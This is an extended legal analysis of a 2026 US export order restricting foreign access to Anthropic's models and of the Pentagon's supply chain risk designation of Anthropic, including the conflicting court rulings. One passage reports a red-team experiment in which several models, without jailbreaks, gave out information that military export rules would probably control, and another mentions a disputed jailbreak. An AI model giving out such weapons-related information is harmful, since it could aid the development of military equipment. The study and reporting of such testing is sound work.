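Nvidia's treatment gives a better idea of what a favored American company can expect. In November 2026 Huang resigned over allegations about his private life that had raised security concerns. Trump publicly called for his return, and the board reinstated him the next day. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but told Nvidia to continue its "thorough internal investigation" of its compliance with export controls. Cameron reported that about a week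 later, Trump told a newspaper he had thought about the government taking a stake in the company. Nvidia has the President's support, but he decides what it may sell and how much it must pay.

A lab on bad terms with the White House, as Anthropic was in June, could not count on such relief. Relief might also come too late for the people who chose to defy the order. ZTE regained access to its suppliers after about three months, but by then it had replaced all its directors.

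## Whether an order on model access is lawful, and how a company can contest it

ZTE, Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials all settled with BIS, so no court had to decide whether BIS had read its rules correctly. An AI lab that received an order like the one Anthropic received would have more reason to go to court than those companies did. BIS can penalize a lab only for breaking a lawful order, and before Anthropic's order, Commerce had never treated access to a hosted model as an export. If a court ruled that such access is not an export, most of the alleged violations would have no legal basis, even if the lab had openly defied the order.

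Lutnick cited two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a part of ECRA that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was 15 CFR § 744.22(b), the BIS rule on foreign military intelligence. The government needs only one of them, but both cover only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If answering a prompt is none of these, neither ground supports an order about ordinary users.

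### Is answering a prompt an export?

For a user abroad, BIS would have to show that an item left the country. When an engineer in Toronto used Fable 5, the weights stayed on the servers and only an answer reached Canada. For a foreign user in the United States, such as a student in Ohio, BIS would have to show a release of "technology" or source code. This part of the definition expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

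A Fable 5 user sees an answer, which reveals very little about how the model works. Showing someone an answer is therefore hard to count as a release under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, which covers only inspections and exchanges that reveal technology or source code. BIS adopted these definitions in 2016, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained at the time that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either.

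BIS's earlier advice, given in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export also counts against the government. Mayer Brown reports that companies across the industry rely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) described this as BIS's current position in January, five months before the letter.

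An agency can change how it interprets a rule, and advice to one company about ordinary software does not bind it forever. Still, a judge would want to know why BIS, without amending the text, adopted a different reading on June 12 from the one it had held since 2009.

The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so giving them access slowly transfers the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing model access to sharing object code. An engineer can, with difficulty, work backward from object code to source code, yet BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison works well for the student in Ohio but less well for the engineer in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an export.

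Distillation is also a poor justification for an order this broad. Because distilling a model takes so many queries, the risk might justify limits on heavy use or on suspicious groups of accounts, but it hardly justifies requiring a hospital to get a license to summarize a patient's notes.

Rozenshtein suggested a better argument for the government, that some answers may themselves be technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using controlled items. If Fable 5 explained to a user in Toronto how to build a controlled cyberattack tool, BIS would not need to prove anything about the weights, because the answer itself would have gone to Canada.

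Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* supports this view with an experiment. The Law Reform Institute and an expert on military export rules asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that those rules would probably control in at least one category of weapons or military equipment. The testers used no jailbreaks, but they did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate. The essay argues that the developer is the exporter because it decides who gets access, and that it would not automatically be excused from civil liability if a user tricked the model.

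This argument is strong for particular answers but weak for a whole model, because most answers contain nothing that BIS controls. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Rozenshtein himself wrote that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, a claim the company disputed.

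The argument would also make a penalty case much smaller. BIS would have to search the lab's logs for answers that contained controlled technology, then show that each went to someone from a country for which a license was required. The Just Security essay points out that the same information might be freely shared with a Canadian but not with a Russian. A lab with 100,000 foreign accounts might have a few dozen provable violations. BIS could bring such a case against any developer, including one that had never received a letter.

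Commerce has a much better case on staff who handle the weights than on customers. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat weights as technology. BIS did too in January 2025, when it created a control list entry for them, 4E091, in which the E stands for technology. A lab could argue that weights are more like object code because nobody can read them, but making that doubtful argument would put its good case about customers at risk. It would do better to obey the part of the order that covers these employees.

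### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

BIS created § 744.22 in January 2021. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains that Congress had directed the President to control exports, and the activities of Americans, connected with foreign military intelligence services. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers countries under the strictest controls, such as Iran and North Korea.

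The rule's definitions also narrow it. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian spy agencies come under a different section. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on certain military items in support of one of these organizations.

Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, such an organization. The government would rely on the word "diversion", because it means BIS doesn't have to show that the buyer is a spy. A GRU officer could open an account in Toronto under a false name, or pay somebody there to pass on the answers, and the same could happen in any country, so there is some risk everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the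 models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis in the public record for finding a risk.

This reasoning has no obvious limit. Anybody can pass on almost anything, so if that possibility were enough, BIS could use a rule about a dozen or so countries to restrict any product everywhere. The order did not cover Americans, who could pass on answers just as easily. Yet it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

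The June order is hard to defend because it is so broad. Commerce could more easily defend an order that restricted only accounts in the listed countries, or accounts elsewhere that showed signs of a connection to one of these services. It might not need to prove an export, because Congress also told the President to control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence. But Anthropic was already trying to keep foreign adversaries off the models, so an order this narrow would have had little of the June order's effect.

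### The skipped interagency process

The other ground, the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, supports the government on one point. It allows Commerce to use interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so an is-informed letter is a proper way to control an emerging technology.

However, Commerce may use this power only on technology that the government has identified through a process described in the same section. The President leads that process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. The process must also include a public comment period.

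Nobody has pointed to such a process for Fable 5 or models like it. The government might cite a November 2018 notice in which Commerce asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence. But asking whether a technology belongs on a list does not identify it, and the list described AI only in broad categories.

Two Democrats and two Republicans raised the problem in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, that listed 12 questions and requested answers by June 26. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what authority it had for skipping that process. They also asked for the factual basis for the military intelligence risk, who had carried out the technical evaluations, and whether other public models had the same capability. Several questions concerned how the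 restriction would end, including who would decide and by what criteria.

Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House budget hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

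That answer works for the military intelligence rule, which has no interagency step, but not for § 4817, where the interagency process determines what Commerce may control. Given Kessler's testimony, the government must rely mostly on § 744.22, which was never meant for a worldwide ban, unless it can show that an earlier review covered these models.

Kessler also told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later praised even the original safeguards, so a lab would want the evaluation in evidence. The government would probably resist on security grounds.

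Commerce also may not use § 4817 to control anything covered by the IEEPA exemption for informational materials, a limit that has received little attention. The Harvard essay says the EAR lack this exemption, which is true of the regulations in general, but Congress wrote it into this section of ECRA. No court has decided whether a hosted model or its answers are informational materials, but if they are, § 4817 cannot support the order.

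The Harvard essay suggests the EAR's exception for published software as another possible defense. It looks less promising, because Anthropic never published Fable 5 for people to copy, and the Just Security essay argues that an answer written for one user is not a publication either.

Commerce could avoid some of these problems by setting a public standard. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, in which BIS could describe the technical features that make a model dangerous. The control would apply to every developer whose model has those features, so it would be harder to portray as an attack on one company. It still would not settle whether answering a prompt is an export.

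### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Congress has considered closing this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate, license and penalize under ECRA.

The bill text in the Congressional Record defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located". The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that using the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. On its face, the definition covers a foreign student in Ohio as well as a foreign engineer in Toronto, since neither is in the data center. It also includes negligent access, though the bill would not make it easier to convict anyone of a crime. The Secretary would have to keep congressional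 committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

If this version became law, a lab would lose its best argument against future orders. It could still dispute whether the Secretary had made the required finding, or raise constitutional claims. Congress could not make earlier access a crime after the fact.

The Senate version, which Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced in December 2025, is narrower. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief mainly about rented AI chips, argues that the bill defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A company that rents out processors plainly offers infrastructure, but a hosted model such as a chatbot might fall outside the bill because it is finished software.

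After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. On June 25, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and no Senate vote is known to have followed.

A lab's lawyers would argue that the House would not have voted to give BIS a power it already had. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill roughly that way. The vote is useful evidence but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power. When Sen. McCormick's office announced the Senate version, it said only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The advisory opinions are better evidence because they are BIS's own reading of its rules.

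### How the November chip rule reaches remote computing

In November 2026, without waiting for the bill, BIS issued a rule on data centers abroad that rent American chips to Chinese companies. The rule regulates the chips rather than the renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will be used in such data centers. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

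The requirement applies when a data center provides these customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (BIS's measure of chip speed), equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS adds together data centers that operators have linked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement simply by spreading its Chinese customers across several of them.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data center in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the change of use requires a license. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements can be contested. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19,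 2027.

BIS has a stronger legal basis here than it had with Anthropic, because a chip is a physical item shipped to another country. BIS can attach conditions to the shipment, including on who will use the chip remotely. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. If BIS already had power over remote access itself, it could have regulated that access directly.

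A lab could use this against another order like the one in June. But the government can answer that agencies often choose the simplest of several powers, and that controlling a few hundred chips in one building is simpler than controlling thousands of users.

The same rule formally removed 4E091, the control list entry for model weights. Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created the entry. Weights can still be subject to the EAR without their own entry, and § 744.22 applies to "any item" under those regulations, so the removal doesn't make it legal to send weights to the GRU. But it leaves BIS without a general, published rule for weights, which makes individual letters more important.

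### What a court can review

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, poorly explained or contrary to statute. For export controls, however, the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts nearly everything Commerce does under this part of ECRA from the APA's rules on public comment and judicial review. The main exception is for cases in which BIS seeks a civil penalty.

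The previous export law contained this exemption in almost the same words (U.S. Code, *§2412. Administrative procedure and judicial review*, 2000). The National Academies concluded that, under that law, exporters could get a court to review an enforcement case far more easily than a purely administrative decision.

Courts can still hear some challenges to export controls. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, noted that exporters could still bring constitutional claims and claims that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Two years earlier, in *United States v. Mandel*, the same court had refused to let criminal defendants challenge the decision to control exports of a particular product. These decisions could matter a good deal for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both based in San Francisco.

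These cases suggest that judges would be reluctant to decide whether the Amazon jailbreak was dangerous, which was the issue people argued about most in June. They would be more willing to decide whether answering a prompt is an export, because that depends on the meaning of a legal text.

Even on the legal question, a lab that sues would find it hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared a claim that an agency acted beyond its powers to a Hail Mary pass. Such a claim generally succeeds only if the agency did something that a statute specifically prohibits. The ban on controlling informational materials under § 4817 is such a prohibition. The argument that a prompt is not an export fits this test less well, because it concerns how far an agency's power extends.

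A lab could also argue that Congress has not clearly granted a power this large. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect explicit authority for decisions of vast economic and political significance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that this doctrine, among other rules, would require new legislation before an agency could run an approval system for AI models. The government would reply that its order was narrow, restricting two models from one company for 18 days. The lab's best response is that the same legal reasoning would allow broader restrictions. Mayer Brown warns that if remote access is an export, BIS could extend its control to foreign users of any cloud product that uses AI.

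### Speech, due process and the right to a jury

Mark and Scher expect courts to extend free speech protection to a model's algorithms and to the text people create with it, but not to its weights. They class limits on API access as an administrative prior restraint, a system in which officials must approve speech in advance. Courts are hostile to such systems but sometimes allow them if the official has to decide quickly and the applicant can get to a judge soon afterwards. The June order had no deadline, BIS was reviewing applications with a presumption of denial, and ECRA blocked the usual route to a judge. A lab would therefore have a better chance attacking the procedure than arguing that the government may never restrict access to a model.

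Anthropic might also have argued that the order was retaliation for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A retaliation claim does not depend on the meaning of "export", but the company would have to prove motive, and officials would point to the warnings from Amazon and others. Courts have already disagreed about the Pentagon's own measures against Anthropic. One judge called them illegal and baseless (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), while a divided appeals panel allowed them (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

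Anthropic could argue that the government violated due process by explaining little about its reasons for the order in the letter and giving the company little chance to respond. In an emergency, however, the government can often act first and hold a hearing later. A judge might accept 18 days without a hearing but not six months, so this claim gets stronger the longer an order lasts.

Due process also requires fair warning of what is illegal. That would protect a lab that relied on the advisory opinions before it received a letter, but it would offer little protection afterwards, because the letter itself is a warning.

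In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to fine someone for fraud, because the Seventh Amendment gives the defendant a right to a jury. BIS also decides on fines without a jury, so a lab contesting a fine would cite the case.

The government has a reasonable answer. The Court relied on the close resemblance between securities fraud and the fraud that juries have judged for centuries, and no such tradition exists for exporting without a license. The Court also recognized that Congress can let agencies decide some matters without a jury, including some that involve foreign commerce. A lab accused of lying to BIS would have a better claim to a jury than one accused of serving foreigners, because a false statement looks more like fraud. The ruling concerned fines, so BIS could probably still issue a denial order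 without a jury, which might hurt the lab more than a fine.

### Obeying and suing: the Legion LegalTech case

The safest way to contest an order is to obey it and ask a court to strike it down. The lab loses its foreign business in the meantime but builds up no penalties. Anthropic obeyed and negotiated instead of suing, and a customer filed the lawsuit.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. It sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order covered them directly. That makes Legion a better plaintiff than a customer with only American staff, whom the order did not cover.

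Legion asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the shutdown. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond both ECRA and IEEPA. It also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials.

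Commerce withdrew the order seven days after Legion sued. No ruling or dismissal in the case is known. The government would presumably argue that the case is moot because there is no longer an order to strike down. Legion could answer that a defendant cannot end a lawsuit just by temporarily stopping the conduct, especially since Commerce has reserved the right to impose the requirement again. Courts also sometimes hear disputes that are likely to recur but always end before a court can rule.

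If Legion loses on that point, orders of this kind may be almost impossible to test in court. Commerce could impose one, get the promises it wants from the company, and withdraw the order before a judge rules on whether it was lawful. The company will rarely object, because restoring its product matters more to it than setting a precedent.

### Asking for an injunction first

A lab could instead sue immediately and ask a judge to block the order before it does serious damage. The lab would need to show that it is likely to win, that waiting would cause harm a later judgment could not repair, and that an injunction serves the public interest. Judges tend to defer to the government on that last point when officials cite national security.

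A company may also have no time to contest an order before it must comply. The June order took effect as soon as Anthropic received it, late on a Friday, so Anthropic could not have challenged it beforehand. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or two, but a lab that kept serving foreigners over the weekend would risk a penalty for each of them if the judge refused.

The lab could avoid most of that risk by blocking foreign users for a few days, until a first ruling. It could also narrow the dispute by keeping its foreign staff away from the weights and blocking the countries listed in § 744.22. It would then be asking the judge to restore access only for ordinary users in places like Canada and France, for whom the government's legal argument is weakest.

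An injunction may not fully protect a company. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the government can punish a company for what it did under an injunction that a higher court later overturns. A careful lab would ask the government to agree in writing not to seek penalties for that conduct.

### Disobeying and raising the defense later

A lab that disobeys can argue in its defense that the order was invalid. In one respect this is the strongest legal position, because BIS has to prove that the lab exported something without a license, while a lab that sues has to meet the very high standard for showing that Commerce exceeded its powers. If answering a prompt is not an export, BIS cannot prove a violation, and the lab doesn't need to show that the government broke a specific prohibition. ECRA also restores the ordinary hearing rights in penalty cases.

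It is also the most dangerous route in practice. In an administrative case, the lab would argue first to a judge who can only recommend a decision, and then to Kessler, who has already defended the order before Congress. The first independent ruling might come a year or more after the lab refused to obey. Meanwhile, BIS could issue a temporary denial order covering everything the lab exports. Violations would also keep accumulating, and if the lab lost, the maximum fine, counting one violation per account, would be in the billions.

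In a criminal case, the lab would get an independent judge and a jury from the start, and the advisory opinions would help it argue that it had not acted willfully, but few executives would want to risk prison to test this.

A lab might argue that penalties this heavy are unconstitutional. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make the fines for disobeying its railroad rates so severe that no company would dare to challenge the rates in court. The argument is weaker if the lab could have obeyed the order and sued. But the government would find it awkward to tell one court that the lab should have sued after telling another that ECRA barred the suit or that withdrawal of the order had made the suit moot.

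A company can sometimes defend itself by proving that an agency's order was invalid. But if the government obtains an injunction from a court, the company generally has to obey it until a higher court overturns it, even if the injunction is wrong. A lab that kept its model running despite the injunction could be tried for contempt without the judge having to decide whether answering a prompt is an export.

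## Exclusion from government business

A lab that persuades a court to strike down an order on model access can still lose the government as a customer. Agencies choose their own suppliers and can drop one that has broken no law. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic in March 2026, three months before the export order, and the two courts that have since ruled on the dispute disagree on some of the main questions.

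### How the sanctions work

| Sanction | Trigger | Process | Duration | Who else it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | The agency's convenience, or the supplier's failure to perform | None beforehand for convenience; usually a chance to fix a failure | The rest of that contract | Subcontractors on it |
| Supply chain risk designation, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system | Written finding and notice to Congress; the statute requires no prior notice to the supplier | No set limit | Contractors that supply those systems |
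| Supply chain risk designation, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Risk that any person will sabotage or manipulate a product | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency can postpone if the matter is urgent | No set limit | Contractors using the product in the agency's systems |
| Suspension | Adequate evidence of misconduct and a need to act at once | Notice, then 30 days to respond while the suspension is in force | Up to 18 months, or longer if legal proceedings begin | All federal agencies; contractors, for many subcontracts |
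| Debarment | A conviction, a civil judgment or other proof of serious misconduct | Notice and 30 days to respond; a hearing if the facts are in dispute | Usually up to three years | The same as suspension |
| False Claims Act lawsuit | A knowingly false claim for payment, or a lie that supports one | A civil case in federal court | The government usually has six years to sue | Anyone who caused the false claim |

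An agency can end nearly any contract for its own convenience. It pays for finished work and the reasonable costs of closing out the contract, but not for the profit the supplier expected to make.

A supply chain risk designation goes further because it applies to the product as well as the contract. A contractor cannot build the product into the agency's systems, even if the agency does not buy it directly. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 to keep sabotaged technology out of the Pentagon's most sensitive systems. Section 4713, passed in 2018, is available to federal agencies generally and covers more of what they buy. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review its use.

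Suspension and debarment apply across the government. Officials must decide whether a company is honest and reliable enough to do business with, and procurement rules forbid them to debar it as punishment. A lab that had knowingly broken an export order would be an obvious candidate for debarment. It would keep its private customers, though, and might keep some business with federal contractors. Contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, but the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, which might include a standard chatbot subscription.

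The False Claims Act punishes lies told to get government money. A lab could violate it by certifying that it had complied with an order while secretly serving barred users, if the certification mattered to the agency's decision to pay. Reckless disregard for the truth is enough for liability, but openly refusing an order or a contract term does not by itself violate the act. The government can recover three times its loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. An employee who reports the fraud by filing a lawsuit can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers.

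Contractors could also be liable under this act. Suppose a software firm certifies that it does not use Claude on Pentagon work, knowing that its engineers still do, and sends 12 monthly invoices of $1 million each. If a court found that the government had lost the full $12 million, the firm would owe $36 million plus up to about $336,000 in penalties. The court might find a much smaller loss if the software worked. Still, a careful firm might decide it is safer to ban Claude everywhere than to track how each engineer uses it.

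### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides dispute little of it.

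Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct lethal weapons by itself, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

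On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5pm on February 27 to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or might use the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

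### The President's order and Hegseth's ban

In a social media post at 3:47pm on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

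Agencies began complying that day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Energy Department's nuclear security agency later issued stop-work orders.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, using both statutes. They were based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

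Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to bring two cases, one in San Francisco against the section 3252 designation and the social media orders, and one in the D.C. Circuit against the section 4713 designation. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all the actions challenged in the San Francisco case.

The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to pause the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors could therefore use Claude in their other business but, as MeriTalk reported, not on defense contracts.

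### What Judge Lin decided in August

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the facts that mattered were not in dispute.

**Retaliation.** The government argued that a contract negotiation is not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin disagreed with both arguments, finding that limits on military AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in a contract, and that officials had tied their actions to what the company said in public. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company became more hostile in the press. The department had also worked under the same two limits for years without calling them a security risk.

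Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer. Lin held that this did not help the government here, because a customer does not normally forbid other companies to trade with a supplier it has dropped. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more lenient to the government.

**Lack of prior process.** Lin held that the government had violated due process because it gave Anthropic no notice or chance to respond before labeling it a security risk and barring it from federal work. The government replied that the company could object afterwards. Lin accepted that this is enough in a real emergency but found no evidence of one. An earlier exchange might well have changed the outcome, since Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government eventually stopped relying on the claim that the company could.

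**Misuse of section 3252.** The government's remaining theory was that Anthropic could not be trusted and might sabotage a future version of Claude. At a July hearing, its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them like hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). Lin answered that this is true of every developer's models. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might secretly sabotage a system, but Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms.

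Hegseth had also skipped steps the law requires. He never explained why milder measures would not work. The under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

**The ban on contractors.** The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban, and argued that he could not have meant it literally. Lin struck it down anyway. Hegseth had called the decision final and never withdrawn it, and the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by not renewing the contracts of companies that ignored it.

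Anthropic also claimed that individual agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority. It won that claim against the Pentagon and eight others, including Treasury, State and Homeland Security. It lost against Commerce, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision. Four bodies that had taken no part, including the Federal Reserve's board, won on every claim.

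The government also defeated the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin held that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing, and that breaking a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation. The ruling leaves open whether a President may order every agency to drop a supplier for reasons other than its speech.

The government asked Lin to leave the designation in force while the department corrected its mistakes. She instead set aside both the designation and Hegseth's ban, and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the President's order. She could not direct an order at the President himself, who was not a party. She also refused to delay the injunction by a week. The Pentagon can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and buy from another company.

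The government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is not clear whether the government has appealed the August judgment.

### The opposite result in Washington

Four weeks later, Anthropic lost its other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the section 4713 designation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

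Under section 3252, a supply chain risk requires an adversary, whereas section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that manipulation requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote off switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

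Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deception. Congress attached "maliciously" to one item in the list and not to "manipulate", which supports the majority's reading. But on that reading every frontier model fits the definition, because every developer shapes its model's behavior through training, and little besides the Secretary's judgment determines which company is a threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

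The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The two courts disagree much more on the Constitution. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. He also held that the need for speed justified notifying Anthropic after excluding it, and that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since responded and Hegseth had turned the company down again.

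Lin had more evidence of motive to consider, because the case in her court challenged the President's and Hegseth's posts. That may explain part of the disagreement over speech, but it doesn't explain the disagreement over urgency, since Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and gave the same reasons.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) calls a rehearing likely, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive. Meanwhile the designation stays in force.

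### What the government can still do to a lab that refuses

Both courts accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes but may not exclude one because of its opinions, though Katsas did not think the Pentagon had done so. A lab that refuses a government demand and publicly criticizes it can expect a dispute over whether the refusal or the criticism led to its exclusion. Officials who write down their reasons before acting and say nothing on social media will be much harder to defeat in court than Hegseth was.

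They also have good reason to use section 4713 next time, because its definition is broader and every challenge goes to the court that has already upheld it. Under the September ruling, an agency could probably write a demand into its contracts, such as access to new models before release, and treat a refusal as evidence of risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

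Section 4713 fits less well when a lab defies an export order, because serving a customer in Toronto without a license does not make a model less reliable on a Pentagon network. If officials worry that a company willing to ignore one order might ignore others, debarment suits that concern better, and it would give the lab a right to answer the accusation.

A company that wins in court may still not get its government business back. According to MeriTalk, Michael said that by June the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology, with OpenAI and Google among the replacements. Lin's ruling two months later did not require the department to reverse any of those changes.

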